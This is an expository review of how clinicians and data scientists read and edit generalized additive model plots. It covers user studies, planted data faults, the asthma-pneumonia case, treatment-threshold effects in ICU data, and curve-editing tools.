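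The twelve doctors could have produced twelve different models from the same 68 functions, which weakens the argument that doctors can validate a GAM once and then rely on it. The study did not measure which of these models would have been safer or more accurate. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that a multidisciplinary team should review the model and repeat the review regularly, for example monthly, after retraining on new data. A team would at least have to discuss its disagreements, but nobody has shown that two teams would reach the same decisions.

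### What made the functions hard to review

The doctors also wrote down what helped and what hindered them. The most common positive comment, made nine times, was that the plots were easy to use. Five comments praised straight-line relationships, and five praised the feature that displayed exact values under the mouse pointer. These were the most common complaints:

| What hindered interpretation | Comments |
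|---|---|
| Heatmaps with weak colours and no sharp borders | 7 |
| Risk that fluctuates with small changes in the input | 7 |
| Parts of a function that contradict medical knowledge | 6 |
| Steps too narrow to see or to find with the mouse | 5 |
| Strange behaviour at very high or low values | 5 |
| Slow search for a given risk in a heatmap | 4 |

Some of these problems came from settings that an analyst can change. The software divided inputs into up to 256 steps, and Hegselmann and colleagues suggest using fewer. They also used the same risk scale for curves and heatmaps, which made the small contributions in the heatmaps look pale. A separate scale for the heatmaps would make their patterns easier to see, but readers might then overestimate how much those patterns matter.

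Other problems came from the inputs. Half of the 34 inputs were averages over 48 hours and half were standard deviations, which measure how much a reading varied. Doctors made the most errors when reading values off the standard deviation curves. They know what a heart rate of 120 means, but they seldom think about a standard deviation of 15 in heart rate.

The model contained both the total Glasgow Coma Scale score and its components, which caused concurvity. While preparing the questionnaire, Hegselmann and colleagues noticed that a reader has to interpret such curves as a group, which they say contradicts the modularity of a GAM. Two of the eight functions they chose were heatmaps involving the motor component. The doctors had to accept or reject each heatmap on its own, although the total score, elsewhere in the model, contained some of the same information.

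Reducing the model to a size that people could review also cost accuracy:

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 714 | 0.872 |
| Best neural network in an earlier benchmark | | 0.870 |
| Logistic regression | 714 | 0.848 |
| GA2M with all pairs | 34 | 0.852 |
| GA2M with 34 pairs, used in the review | 34 | 0.850 |
| Logistic regression | 34 | 0.794 |

The full GA2M matched the neural network, while the 34-input version the doctors reviewed was only about as good as a logistic regression with 714 inputs. Almost all of the loss came from dropping inputs rather than from dropping heatmaps. The loss was larger on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.533 to 0.456. This measure focuses on how well a model picks out the patients who die. The comparison probably overstates how much performance a smaller model has to lose, because the researchers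 chose the 34 inputs for being meaningful to doctors. They suggest automatic selection might find a small set that predicts better.

More recent clinical research has concentrated on explanations of black boxes. *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (2026) followed a user study with 12 stroke clinicians. It replaces continuous inputs with categories from clinical guidelines, because even faithful explanations can cause confusion, mistrust or over-reliance if they do not match how clinicians reason. The doctors in Münster had similar difficulties with standard deviations and fluctuating curves. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) write in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* that it remains unclear which types of explanation clinicians value most. One reason for the shortage of evidence is that realistic tests with experts take considerable resources, so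 many researchers use lay participants or simplified tasks instead (*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 2026).

### Data scientists and planted problems

Data scientists often read GAM plots to check for problems in the data or the model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well they do this. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems that come up in their work, then built six such problems into a task for eleven others at a large technology company.

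The eleven participants each examined a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used a GAM with plots from InterpretML. The other five used SHAP plots of a black box made of boosted trees, which was about as accurate as the GAM. Everyone had a printed tutorial, and the questions pointed them to the parts of the model where the problems were.

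The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted a problem as found if a participant showed any sign of confusion or suspicion, or asked for more tests. The participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

One problem imitated a common way of handling missing data. The researchers replaced age with the average, 38, for 10% of the people with high incomes. The model learned that 38-year-olds are especially likely to earn a lot, and a spike appeared at that age in the plot. Four of the eleven participants questioned it. One GAM user instead said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

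The plot accurately showed that the model gave 38-year-olds a higher score, but the participant mistakenly accepted this as a fact about income. The same participant said of the tool, "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more." In this case, the model's transparent structure made the problem visible but also made the participant less inclined to question it.

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the design with ten data scientists at ING Bank, five using GAMs and five using SHAP. He used credit data and planted most of the same problems. The table shows how many people noticed each one.

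| Problem | Kaur and colleagues (11 people) | Baghele (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values replaced by the average | 4 | 9 |
| One category under three different names | 1 | 1 |
| Two inputs with the same information | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrary ranges for a continuous input | 3 | 1 |
| Extreme values | | 1 |
| Old data that may no longer apply | 10 | |
| Too few errors to show how to improve the model | 8 | 4 |

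In the first study, 18 of the 29 successes were on the last two problems. A participant could solve these without noticing anything odd in a plot, by doubting that a model from 1994 still works or that 20 wrong predictions are enough to guide improvements. The other four problems were faults in the data that affected the plots. The eleven participants found these faults in only 11 of 44 chances (25%).

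Nine of the ten bank employees noticed the spike, but the ten together found the other four faults in the data only 5 times out of a possible 40. A sharp spike is probably much easier to notice than two ordinary-looking curves that describe the same thing. Neither study reports these counts separately for GAMs and SHAP, so the counts cannot show which tool is better for finding faults.

Participants who noticed a spike did not always investigate it further. One GAM user at the bank called the jump interesting and asked why it was there, but still gave the top rating of 7 for both their understanding of the plot and its reasonableness. Baghele counted this as a success because the person had noticed something odd, but also as "disuse", his term for not using a tool to its full potential. He found disuse in five participants and over-reliance in three, whereas Kaur and colleagues had found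 mostly over-reliance.

The bank employees were also more cautious. They rated their willingness to deploy the model at 2.85 out of 7, and several wanted to ask colleagues in the business whether its behaviour made sense. Their caution may be due to their training or to working at a bank, but some also gave the model's low accuracy as a reason. The inputs had less familiar names than age or education, which may have made it harder to invent explanations for their effects. The interviews were confidential, so Baghele analysed them all alone and no one else checked his classifications.

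### Reading a plot without knowing its units

Kaur and colleagues followed their eleven interviews with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw plots from either a GAM or SHAP and answered four multiple-choice questions about them. GAM users were more accurate, felt more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort. Baghele's five GAM users also reported slightly less effort than his five SHAP users, but the groups were too small to confirm the difference.

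The survey is good evidence that the GAM plots were easier to read than the SHAP plots. It does not show that the additive structure was the reason, because the two packages also draw their plots differently. InterpretML draws a GAM curve as a single line, while the corresponding SHAP plot is a cloud of points. Caruana, one of the researchers, helped develop the EBM, so he had some stake in the comparison. The rest of the results were less favourable to both tools.

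The survey also asked participants what the axes of the plots meant. The following results for the score axis combine GAM and SHAP users:

| Description of the score axis | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one input | Ranking of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Not understood | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

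People who did not understand the axis often said that it showed the outcomes in the data or the model's predictions. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it converted the height of one curve directly into a probability. Some people who only repeated the title may have known more than they wrote, since survey respondents have little reason to explain a word like "score" at length. But even if all of them understood the axis, nearly half of the participants did not understand a plot of one input.

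A person can rank inputs or find the highest point of a curve without knowing the units, which explains how GAM users could do well on the multiple-choice questions. But they need the units to judge whether an effect is large enough to matter.

Kaur and colleagues then tested whether participants would notice plots that made no sense. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs in two of the three kinds of plot, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users became more sceptical than SHAP users did. Yet the rearranged names did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for deployment. Few people in any group mentioned being suspicious, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

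The survey could have missed a small effect, because each of the four groups had about fifty people. The ratings also had no consequences, while a data scientist at work would usually have to defend the decision to colleagues. Many participants explained their ratings by the model's accuracy or their own experience, so some may have recognized that the plots looked odd but given them little weight.

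### Confidence and caution

In the survey, people who felt more confident in their understanding did read the plots more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). People with more machine learning experience also read them more accurately, but were less inclined to deploy the model. Overconfidence was more serious when participants judged what the plots implied. For example, a participant could locate a spike at 38 with justified confidence but be wrong to accept it.

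A survey that compares two kinds of plot cannot show whether either is better than no plot. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison in an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. One group used ordinary data-science tools without built-in explanations. Two groups also had static plots, from a GAM or from SHAP, and two had interactive tools.

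The people with static plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. The plots let participants quickly find a plausible answer and stop, whereas those without plots had to examine the data themselves. Interactive tools did not solve the problem, and people found them harder to use.

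This experiment is the strongest evidence that explanations can make professionals less careful, because the researchers compared groups directly and had published their plan in advance. Its main results combine GAMs and SHAP, so the harm from GAM plots alone may be smaller or larger. The finding is compatible with the earlier survey, because GAM plots can be easier to read than SHAP plots even if people given either kind do worse than people who have to explore the data themselves.

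Experience does not seem to protect reliably against misreading explanations. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists use SHAP. Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%, but with groups of eleven and twelve, the difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The novices tended to go through all the plots and let them guide their exploration, while the experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted the plots selectively. These habits could also affect how people read a GAM, but the study did not test one.

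Showing people more than one explanation may make them more cautious. In *Summarize with Caution* (2022), participants who saw several different summaries of which inputs mattered became less certain that they understood the model and more aware of how complicated its behaviour was. They also worried about the time it took to compare the summaries. Showing colleagues several equally accurate GAMs could have similar effects.

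### What professionals want from the plots

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, approached the subject from the other direction and asked what data scientists would do with a good display. They built Gamut, an interactive program for exploring GAMs, after interviewing nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners and reviewing earlier work. From these they drew up six things that such a program should let people do:

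- see how much each input contributed to one prediction;
- compare the reasons for several predictions;
- ask how a prediction would change if an input changed;
- find similar cases;
- find regions where the model is unreliable;
- rank the inputs by importance.

A GAM's curves are enough for the first three. Finding similar cases requires the data. Ranking inputs by their typical effect does too, because an input with a steep curve matters little if nearly everyone has the same value. Judging reliability requires knowing where the data are sparse. Gamut therefore combined the curves with a histogram under each one, a chart that broke down individual predictions, and a table of the original data. When a user selected a house in the table, for example, its position appeared on every curve.

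Twelve professional data scientists, half of whom had only one year of experience with machine learning, then used the program for an hour and a half each. All of them used both the curves, which describe the whole model, and the breakdowns of individual predictions. Novices favored the breakdowns and more experienced people favored the curves, while the most expert switched easily between the two. One participant noticed that many small contributions at the end of a breakdown could add up to a substantial part of the prediction, which a list of only the most important inputs would not have shown.

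Some participants wanted to understand a model so they could learn about the data. Others wanted to improve the model or explain it to the people who would decide whether to use it. They said that different audiences need different amounts of detail. One participant, who worked on privacy, wanted to show the program to lawyers. A complete set of plots may therefore suit the person who checks a model but be too detailed for the person who has to approve it.

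All twelve participants wanted to use Gamut in their own work, and they rated its ease of use at 6 out of 7. They found interaction so natural that they could not think of a way to answer the questions without it. These opinions are useful to designers, but they are not evidence that interaction improves understanding, because nobody in the study used static plots for comparison. The later experiment by Kaur and colleagues did include this comparison and found no benefit from interaction, though it tested different programs.

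Hohman and colleagues report that every participant could answer the questions about the models. This is consistent with the poor results on planted problems, because Gamut's users answered questions about how a model behaved and did not have to find hidden faults. Hohman and colleagues also saw that participants were eager to explain what a plot showed and did not first ask whether it was correct. The same weakness appeared a year later in the response to the spike at 38.

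Gamut also had the advantage of small models, with 7 to 36 inputs and no pairwise terms. Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that its displays become harder to use as inputs are added, and they call displaying pairwise terms an open design problem. One participant with a doctorate in statistics was already concerned about correlated inputs and the missing interactions.

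## Faults found by reading the curves of medical models

Outside experiments, people have found real faults by reading GAMs, and the best-known cases come from medicine.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, and Caruana and colleagues explained why in 2015.

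Another method in the project learned if-then rules, which people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a true pattern in the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

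The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive care and therefore appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, because they could change that one weight by hand.

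The 2015 paper reused one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. A GA2M with 46 single-input terms and 10 heatmaps reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

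*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, a later paper by Lengerich, Caruana and others, reports a GAM of the same data in which asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%. That would lower a patient's risk from 10.9% to 8.9%, for example. Deleting the asthma term would restore the 10.9%, but Caruana and colleagues believe that without hospital care, asthma patients would be at much higher risk than others. Too few of them went without it to estimate from these data how much higher, so anyone who redraws the term has to get that number from another source.

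The case is weaker evidence for GAMs than its fame suggests. The researchers already knew about the asthma pattern, so the GA2M confirmed a fault they had found twenty years earlier from a list of rules. Asthma is also a yes-or-no input, so it has no curve to read, and a logistic regression shows its effect just as clearly.

The paper's other findings make a better case for reading curves. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, with high risk at both ends and no visible effect between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated every rate in the range as normal and recorded it as 0, which was the value for 91% of patients. A logistic regression would have hidden this by fitting a single slope to heart rate.

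The GA2M also made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain look protective, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. In the later GAM, chest pain reduced the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, a larger effect than the one they had found. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, but left this for further investigation.

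### A model with 4,456 terms

An expert can look through 56 plots, but the hospital readmission model in the same paper had 3,956 curves and 500 heatmaps. Its AUC of 0.783 matched that of boosted trees and was well above the 0.752 of logistic regression. Without the heatmaps, the AUC was still 0.780.

Caruana and colleagues sorted the model's terms for each patient by how much each raised the risk, rather than trying to inspect the whole model. They showed the top six terms for three patients. For the patient with a 93% risk, the score is about 5 above the score for an average risk. The top six terms contribute about 1.5 of that, and many smaller terms make up the rest.

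Sorting the terms shows why a particular patient has a high score, but it does not replace the review of the whole model that exposed the problems in the pneumonia data. A reader will find a fault that affects few patients only if they happen to look at one of those patients. A term that wrongly *lowers* risk is even easier to miss, because it sorts to the bottom of the list. If the pneumonia model had been this large, a doctor reading the top six terms for an asthma patient would not have seen asthma among them.

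The paper also suggests ranking terms by their importance to the whole model, for example by how much accuracy falls without them. This helps a reviewer decide where to start, but a term that matters only for a rare condition would rank low.

### Jumps at round numbers

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) uses odd curves to look for problems in medical care as well as in models. Its main idea is that treatment rules visibly affect the shapes of the curves.

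Suppose that the risk of death without treatment rises steadily with some blood value, from 5% at 1 to 8% at 2, 11% at 3 and 14% at 4. Treatment brings the risk to 8% at any value, so doctors should start treating at 2. If they wait until 4, the observed risk climbs to almost 14% just below 4 and then drops suddenly to 8%. A model trained on these patients predicts a lower risk at 4.1 than at 3.9. The drop suggests that patients between 2 and 4 would benefit from earlier treatment. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve has a rounded hump instead of a sudden drop.

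The researchers wrote tests to find both shapes automatically. The jump test replaces a jump with a straight line between the neighbouring points and measures how much worse the model then fits the data. The hump test looks for places where a curve stops rising and starts to fall. It ignores dips because the lowest point of a risk curve is usually the healthy range.

They applied this approach to the pneumonia data and to three versions of the MIMIC intensive-care records, which span three decades at one hospital. In all three versions, the risk associated with blood sodium starts to fall at 150 milliequivalents per litre, so patients above 155 appear safer than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. In the newest version, the risk associated with creatinine, a kidney marker, peaks between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and then falls sharply. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60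 became smoother over the years, but the jump at 80 remained.

Treatment is a better-supported explanation here than in the asthma case, for which the 2015 paper presents no treatment data. In the newest MIMIC records, doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the sodium levels where risk falls, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6.

This still does not prove that earlier treatment would save lives. Some patients with very high creatinine may have been on dialysis for years and be less acutely ill than patients whose kidneys have just begun to fail. That could make the risk curve fall even if dialysis in intensive care made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that sparse data can also produce jumps, and that only prospective studies could establish the cause.

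### A team that removed 18 of 85 functions

Twelve doctors at the University Hospital Münster had judged eight functions with almost no agreement, and the hospital later reviewed a complete model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained an EBM on 15,589 intensive-care stays to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. This happened after 5.7% of stays.

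An automatic procedure reduced 1,423 possible curves to 80 and added five heatmaps. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed all 85 functions together in four hours, or about three minutes per function. At that pace, the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues would take more than 220 hours to review.

The team agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem and could assign more than one to a function:

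| Problem | Functions with the problem | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects how the data were recorded | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Effect cannot be clearly interpreted | 17 | 10 |
| Any of these | 33 | 18 |

The review's clearest success was finding that five curves learned from older data no longer applied to new patients, because the hospital had changed its measurement procedure for a blood-clotting test. Nobody had raised this problem before. The team recognised it from the histograms of patient data shown with the curves, which suggests that reviewers need to see the data as well as the model.

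The team also removed all five heatmaps, which ranked as the model's five most important functions. The reviewers could follow what the heatmaps showed but could not work out what it meant clinically.

The review's effect on the model's accuracy depends on the starting point. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which was the study's main measure, and the AUC. Random guesses would score about 0.06 on the main measure. The margins are standard deviations over five versions of the training data.

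| Model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 curves | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| 80 curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| 80 curves and 5 heatmaps | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| 67 curves left after the review | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

Hegselmann and colleagues write that the review improved performance, and it did compared with the 85 functions the team inspected, which included heatmaps that lowered accuracy. Compared with the model that had 80 curves and none of those heatmaps, the reviewed model scored slightly lower on the first measure and the same on the second. All these differences are small relative to the margins, so the safest conclusion is that the team removed a fifth of the functions with little or no loss of performance.

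The reviewers found problems with most functions but removed only those whose problem was clear and affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that other reviewers would often decide differently. The team also noticed that it tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that it trusted the algorithm more when a function was harder to understand. For instance, it kept the curve for age even though nobody could explain the peak at 60.

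### Editing a curve by hand

If only part of a curve looks wrong, removing the whole function also discards the parts that look right. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, presented GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit part of a curve in a web browser. The user can select a stretch and drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with its neighbour, set it to zero or force it to keep rising. To force a rise, the program finds the rising curve that differs least from the original.

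After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone, for the patients in the selected range, or for a chosen group such as women. It also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. Users can undo any edit and write down the reason for it, and they must confirm all edits before saving the model.

Two physicians on the research team used GAM Changer to help repair two models. One model predicted which of 26,564 children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its curve for body temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F. One of the physicians suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, so treatment came too late to count in the model. The team levelled the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were.

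For breathing rate, the team chose the tool that keeps a curve from falling, because a straight line would have erased a plateau. The physician thought the plateau was real, since asthma and similar conditions often raise a child's breathing rate moderately without sepsis. A person without medical training could easily have removed it by smoothing the curve.

The other model was the pneumonia GAM. The team set the effect of asthma to zero, replaced a jump in risk at age 86 with a slope, and raised the risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones. The last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and led the model to misclassify two more of them, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. Accuracy over all patients is therefore a poor check on edits that affect so few of them.

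Wang and colleagues announced that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model for use, and planned a long-term study of its performance. No results from that study appear to have been published.

Seven data scientists who already used GAMs at work also tried GAM Changer on a loan model. All gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but this doesn't show that their edits improve models. In interviews, all seven said they had seen implausible patterns in their own models, and most already fixed them by removing inputs, retraining with other settings or smoothing curves with their own code. Two who worked in finance had to do so because American lenders must explain rejections to applicants.

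People outside medicine edit EBMs too. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) changes the curves of a trained earthquake model to match known physics. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes removing or adding terms on expert advice, even though this may reduce accuracy.

### Recent medical models

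Reports of medical EBMs from 2026 mostly describe tests on past records. Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, predicted heart injury after surgery at the University Hospital Tübingen. Their EBM had an AUC of 0.730 on patients from later years, compared with 0.524 for a version of the usual clinical score, and it also outperformed three other machine-learning methods. They have designed a system to run the model on live hospital data, but its use in routine care is still planned.

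This model also has a limitation that no curve can show. It was trained only on the 9,824 surgical stays, out of almost 297,000, for which doctors had ordered the blood test that detects heart injury. Sailer and colleagues compared the tested patients with the rest and found that they were older and sicker. They warn against using the model to screen all surgical patients.

Experts can also review a model's inputs before training. In *The world’s oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) used an EBM to predict psychological distress among 288 Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia. Researchers and health practitioners cut a list of 31 inputs to 20. Wang and colleagues call for outside validation and community oversight before any clinical use.

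### How often readers find faults

The clotting test and the missing heart rates each prove that a person can find a serious fault by reading a GAM. But how often this happens is unknown. Calculating it would require knowing how many faults the models contained, and no report includes the faults that every reader missed. Researchers also have little reason to publish a review that found nothing.

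The cases are less independent than they look. The same pneumonia records from the late 1980s appear in the 2015 paper, the demonstration of GAM Changer and the study of round numbers, and Caruana is an author of all three. Lengerich and colleagues used the records again when they asked GPT-4 to look for surprises. In most cases, the people who read the curves had also built the model or worked closely with those who had. They had more time, knowledge and motivation than a doctor who receives a finished model from a vendor. By contrast, when researchers planted faults in the data, data scientists found only about a quarter of them.

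None of these reports had a comparison group either. Someone using a black box might have found the same faults by comparing its predictions for patients with and without asthma, or by checking the data for missing heart rates. In a fair test, researchers would plant known faults in a hospital model, then give some clinical teams the GAM's plots and others different tools. They would count false alarms as well as faults found, because a reviewer could catch every fault by calling every curve suspicious.

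### When the odd curve is right

False alarms matter because people act on them, and an edit that corrects a model for one purpose can make it worse for another. Caruana points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited pneumonia model is a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive. Asthma patients do die less often under that care. The model needs repair only if a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

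Some edits change associations that may be true whatever the model is used for. The 2015 paper suggested that the lower risk after age 100 was probably an accident of sparse data, but it also mentioned that people who live that long may be unusually resilient. The team that later removed the drop had no new evidence about centenarians' risk, but its physicians reasoned that denying care to a frail patient would be worse than treating a robust one unnecessarily. This is a sensible policy for pneumonia, but it rests on a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Wang and colleagues note that the preference could reverse in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

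The seven data scientists disagreed about the loan model, which predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". Another was unwilling to change the curve without asking a finance expert.

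Overlapping inputs make edits harder to judge. Caruana advises analysts to keep suspect inputs during training and edit their terms afterwards. If an analyst removed asthma before training, the model could recover part of its effect through wheezing or chronic lung disease, where nobody would think to look for it. But those terms may hold some of the effect even when asthma is in the model, and deleting the asthma term doesn't remove that part.

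A test on past patients cannot show whether an edit is right, because those patients received the same treatment that produced the odd curve. The unedited asthma term will look accurate on them, and a correct edit will seem to make the model slightly less accurate. Treatment records can help, as they did for sodium and creatinine. An analyst can also train the model on data from another hospital or period and see whether the pattern reappears. A pattern caused by sparse data should disappear, but one caused by treatment will persist wherever doctors follow the same rule.
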